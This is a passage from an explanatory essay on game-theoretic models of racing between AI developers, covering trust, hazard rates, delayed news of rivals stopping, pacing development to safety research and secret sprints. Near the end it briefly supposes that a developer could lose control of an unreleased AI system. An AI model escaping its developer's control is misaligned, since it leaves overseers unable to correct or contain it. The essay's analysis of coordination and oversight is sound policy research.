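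At 8.3% trust, only one pair of firms in 147 consists of two trustworthy ones. In every other pair, at least one firm never stops, and disaster follows whatever the news rate. The example therefore illustrates how monitoring changes incentives, but better monitoring could save very few pairs at this level of trust. At 90% trust, the main danger is that a pair includes a firm that never stops, which is true of 19% of pairs. With an average delay of one year, the chance that two trustworthy firms race forever is at most 0.02%.

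### How much danger the example assumes

A firm can be willing to stop at such low trust only because the race is so dangerous. The next table keeps the news rate at 0.5 and changes only the hazard:

| Hazard per year (*λ*) | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 27% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 6.9% |

At a hazard of 0.6, only slightly above *α*, a firm that waits to verify risks little more than it gains in growth, so it needs much more trust before it will stop at an agreed moment. Patience also affects the trust needed to stop together, which rises from 8.7% to 19% if *r* is 0.3 and the hazard is 1.

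A hazard of 1 a year is close to the most pessimistic figures in the debate. In the scenario behind Gan's model, the last stage of development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is an average hazard of 0.92 a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also reports results for a chance of 25%, and cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Over 18 months, a chance of 25% is a hazard of 0.19 a year, and the survey figures would be 0.07 or less. (The surveys did not ask about a race at full speed, which would presumably be more dangerous.)

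With *α* at 0.5, a hazard of 0.19 puts the firms back in the stage where neither would stop even if it were sure that its rival had, so no amount of trust or monitoring would help them in this model. They would also gain less from coordination. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, developing under a common rule instead of racing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points in the 75% case but by only 21 points in the 25% case.

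Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard. When they allow for an unknown danger level, they assume the firms agree on how likely each possible level is. If the firms' estimates differed, evidence about the danger could raise both trust and the hazard each firm perceives.

### More firms, unequal firms and lasting danger

The argument for a definite stopping point works for any number of firms, as long as each sees the others stop. The last active firm would stop, so the second-to-last can stop and expect the last to follow. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first.

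A firm needs more trust in each rival when it has more rivals, because a single firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster. Suppose a firm needs an 8.7% chance that everyone else will stop, as in the example with a two-year delay. It needs a trust of 8.7% if it has one rival, but 54% in each if it has four rivals whose types are independent. This comparison is rough, because the payoffs would also change with the number of firms, and news would have to arrive from all of them.

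Delayed news is probably a bigger problem when the firms are level, because the danger then continues from the first day. If one firm is ahead and stops, its rival creates no new danger until it catches up, which takes 12 months in Gan's main example. With an average delay of two years, there is a 39% chance that the news arrives within those 12 months.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about cheating. When two equally advanced countries pause, one that secretly restarts is ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. With Gan's original monitoring cost, an agreement between equals can last until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but can never begin if six months is enough. Unequal countries face a different problem because they may not want to stop at the same time, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

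The assumption that danger ends when the firms stop matters even more. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the technology remains as dangerous as it was at its most advanced point. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard, and a firm whose rival has stopped goes on until

*α* ≤ *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*),

where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the example at the start of this section, *λ*′ is 0.4*λ*, so the right side is always below 0.4. Since *α* is 0.5, the firm never stops. A higher hazard can even prolong such a race, because a firm that already expects to lose everything soon has little left to protect.

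A pause in AI development would probably fall between the two versions. Models already in use would still carry some risk, but safety research could reduce it. Developers could also resume work, whereas every stop in *Racing to Ruin* is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that their proof requires this. If firms can restart, the threat of restarting may make the race end later or earlier than it does when stops are permanent.

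### When firms can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months later, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. If that firm goes above it, existing technology remains dangerous, even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

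The firms can therefore pace their development, which means advancing together at the speed of safety research. If they do, profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) without risk. If they race, profits grow at *α* − *β* with a hazard of *λ*, which is constant in the simplest version. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If the rival will race regardless, a leading firm that slows down gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* to avoid the hazard. It will do so for a while on its own if

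*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*.

Below the lower of these boundaries, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between the two, pacing and racing are both equilibria, even with perfect observation. Above the higher one, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every point is not. (These results concern strategies that depend only on how far each firm and safety research have advanced.)

This example uses the same *r* and *α* as before but sets *β* to 0.45, because here *r* must be larger than *α* − *β*. If *g* is 0.5, meaning safety research moves at half its top speed, the boundaries are 0.025 and 0.25 a year. If *g* is 0.8, they fall to 0.01 and 0.1, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

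Firms can pace even if one starts ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's strategy, the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down to wait if waiting is worthwhile. That depends on what the leader expects to happen once the firms are level. In one of their examples, a leader whose rival will keep racing after catching up gets a payoff of 0.340 by waiting and 0.345 by racing from the start, so it races. A leader that expects both firms to pace once they are level will wait.

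The firms must also start pausing soon enough. With *g* at one half and a hazard of 0.1, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety research can catch up within about eight years. If it would take longer, the profits they could expect to survive to enjoy are worth less than the profits from racing on. In *Racing to Ruin*, there is likewise nothing left to protect when the danger outlasts the stop.

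### A hidden sprint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a delay in learning that a rival has advanced, rather than that it has stopped. A new model stays inside the firm for a fixed time, *L*, before it becomes public, earns profits and creates danger. To sustain pacing, each firm paces until it sees that its rival has broken away, and then races forever. By the time the firm sees this, its rival has had a secret lead for time *L*, and the rival keeps that lead after the firm responds.

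A longer lag makes the secret sprint more attractive. With *r* at 0.1, *α* at 0.5, *β* at 0.45 and *g* at one half, the longest lags that still allow pacing are:

| Hazard per year above the safe level | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | None |
| 0.03 | 3.5 months |
| 0.05 | 1.4 years |
| 0.1 | 3.8 years |
| 0.2 | 12 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

These figures probably make pacing look better than it is, because the model assumes that a firm gains nothing from an AI system until it releases it. Developers can use unreleased systems to speed up their own research, so a secret lead could grow before anyone saw it. The model also assumes that unreleased systems pose no danger, although a developer could lose control of one. In this version, too, racing remains an equilibrium at every lag if the firms start level, because a firm that slows down alone does not reduce the danger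 its rival creates.

Both papers find that firms can tolerate longer delays when the hazard is high relative to what racing adds to their profits. If safety research hardly advances, so that *g* is close to zero, the two boundaries in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also match those in *Racing to Ruin*. They become *α* − *β*, the hazard at which the firms would do best to stop together, and *α*, the hazard at which they actually stop.

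Between these two hazard levels, whether the firms stop depends on whether stopping is permanent. In *Racing to Ruin*, they keep racing, because a firm that has stopped for good cannot punish a rival that carries on. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that has stopped can start racing again, and this threat can hold both firms back. In the example where the hazard grows by 49% a year, stopping at the lower level instead of the higher one would cut the chance of disaster from 63% to 31%. Reversible pauses may therefore be better than permanent ones if each side can see the other restart in time.

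Faster information always helps to sustain pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but it can prevent a joint stop in *Racing to Ruin*. The results differ because only *Racing to Ruin* includes doubt about whether a rival would ever hold back. Without that doubt, faster information does no harm in that model either.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, to follow their progress before release. Evaluators inside a laboratory could also report that it had stopped. Their reports would make a secret sprint less rewarding, but rivals would also lose less by waiting for confirmation before stopping. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, this side effect prevents a joint stop and leaves nothing in its place only when trust is between about 7% and 12%.
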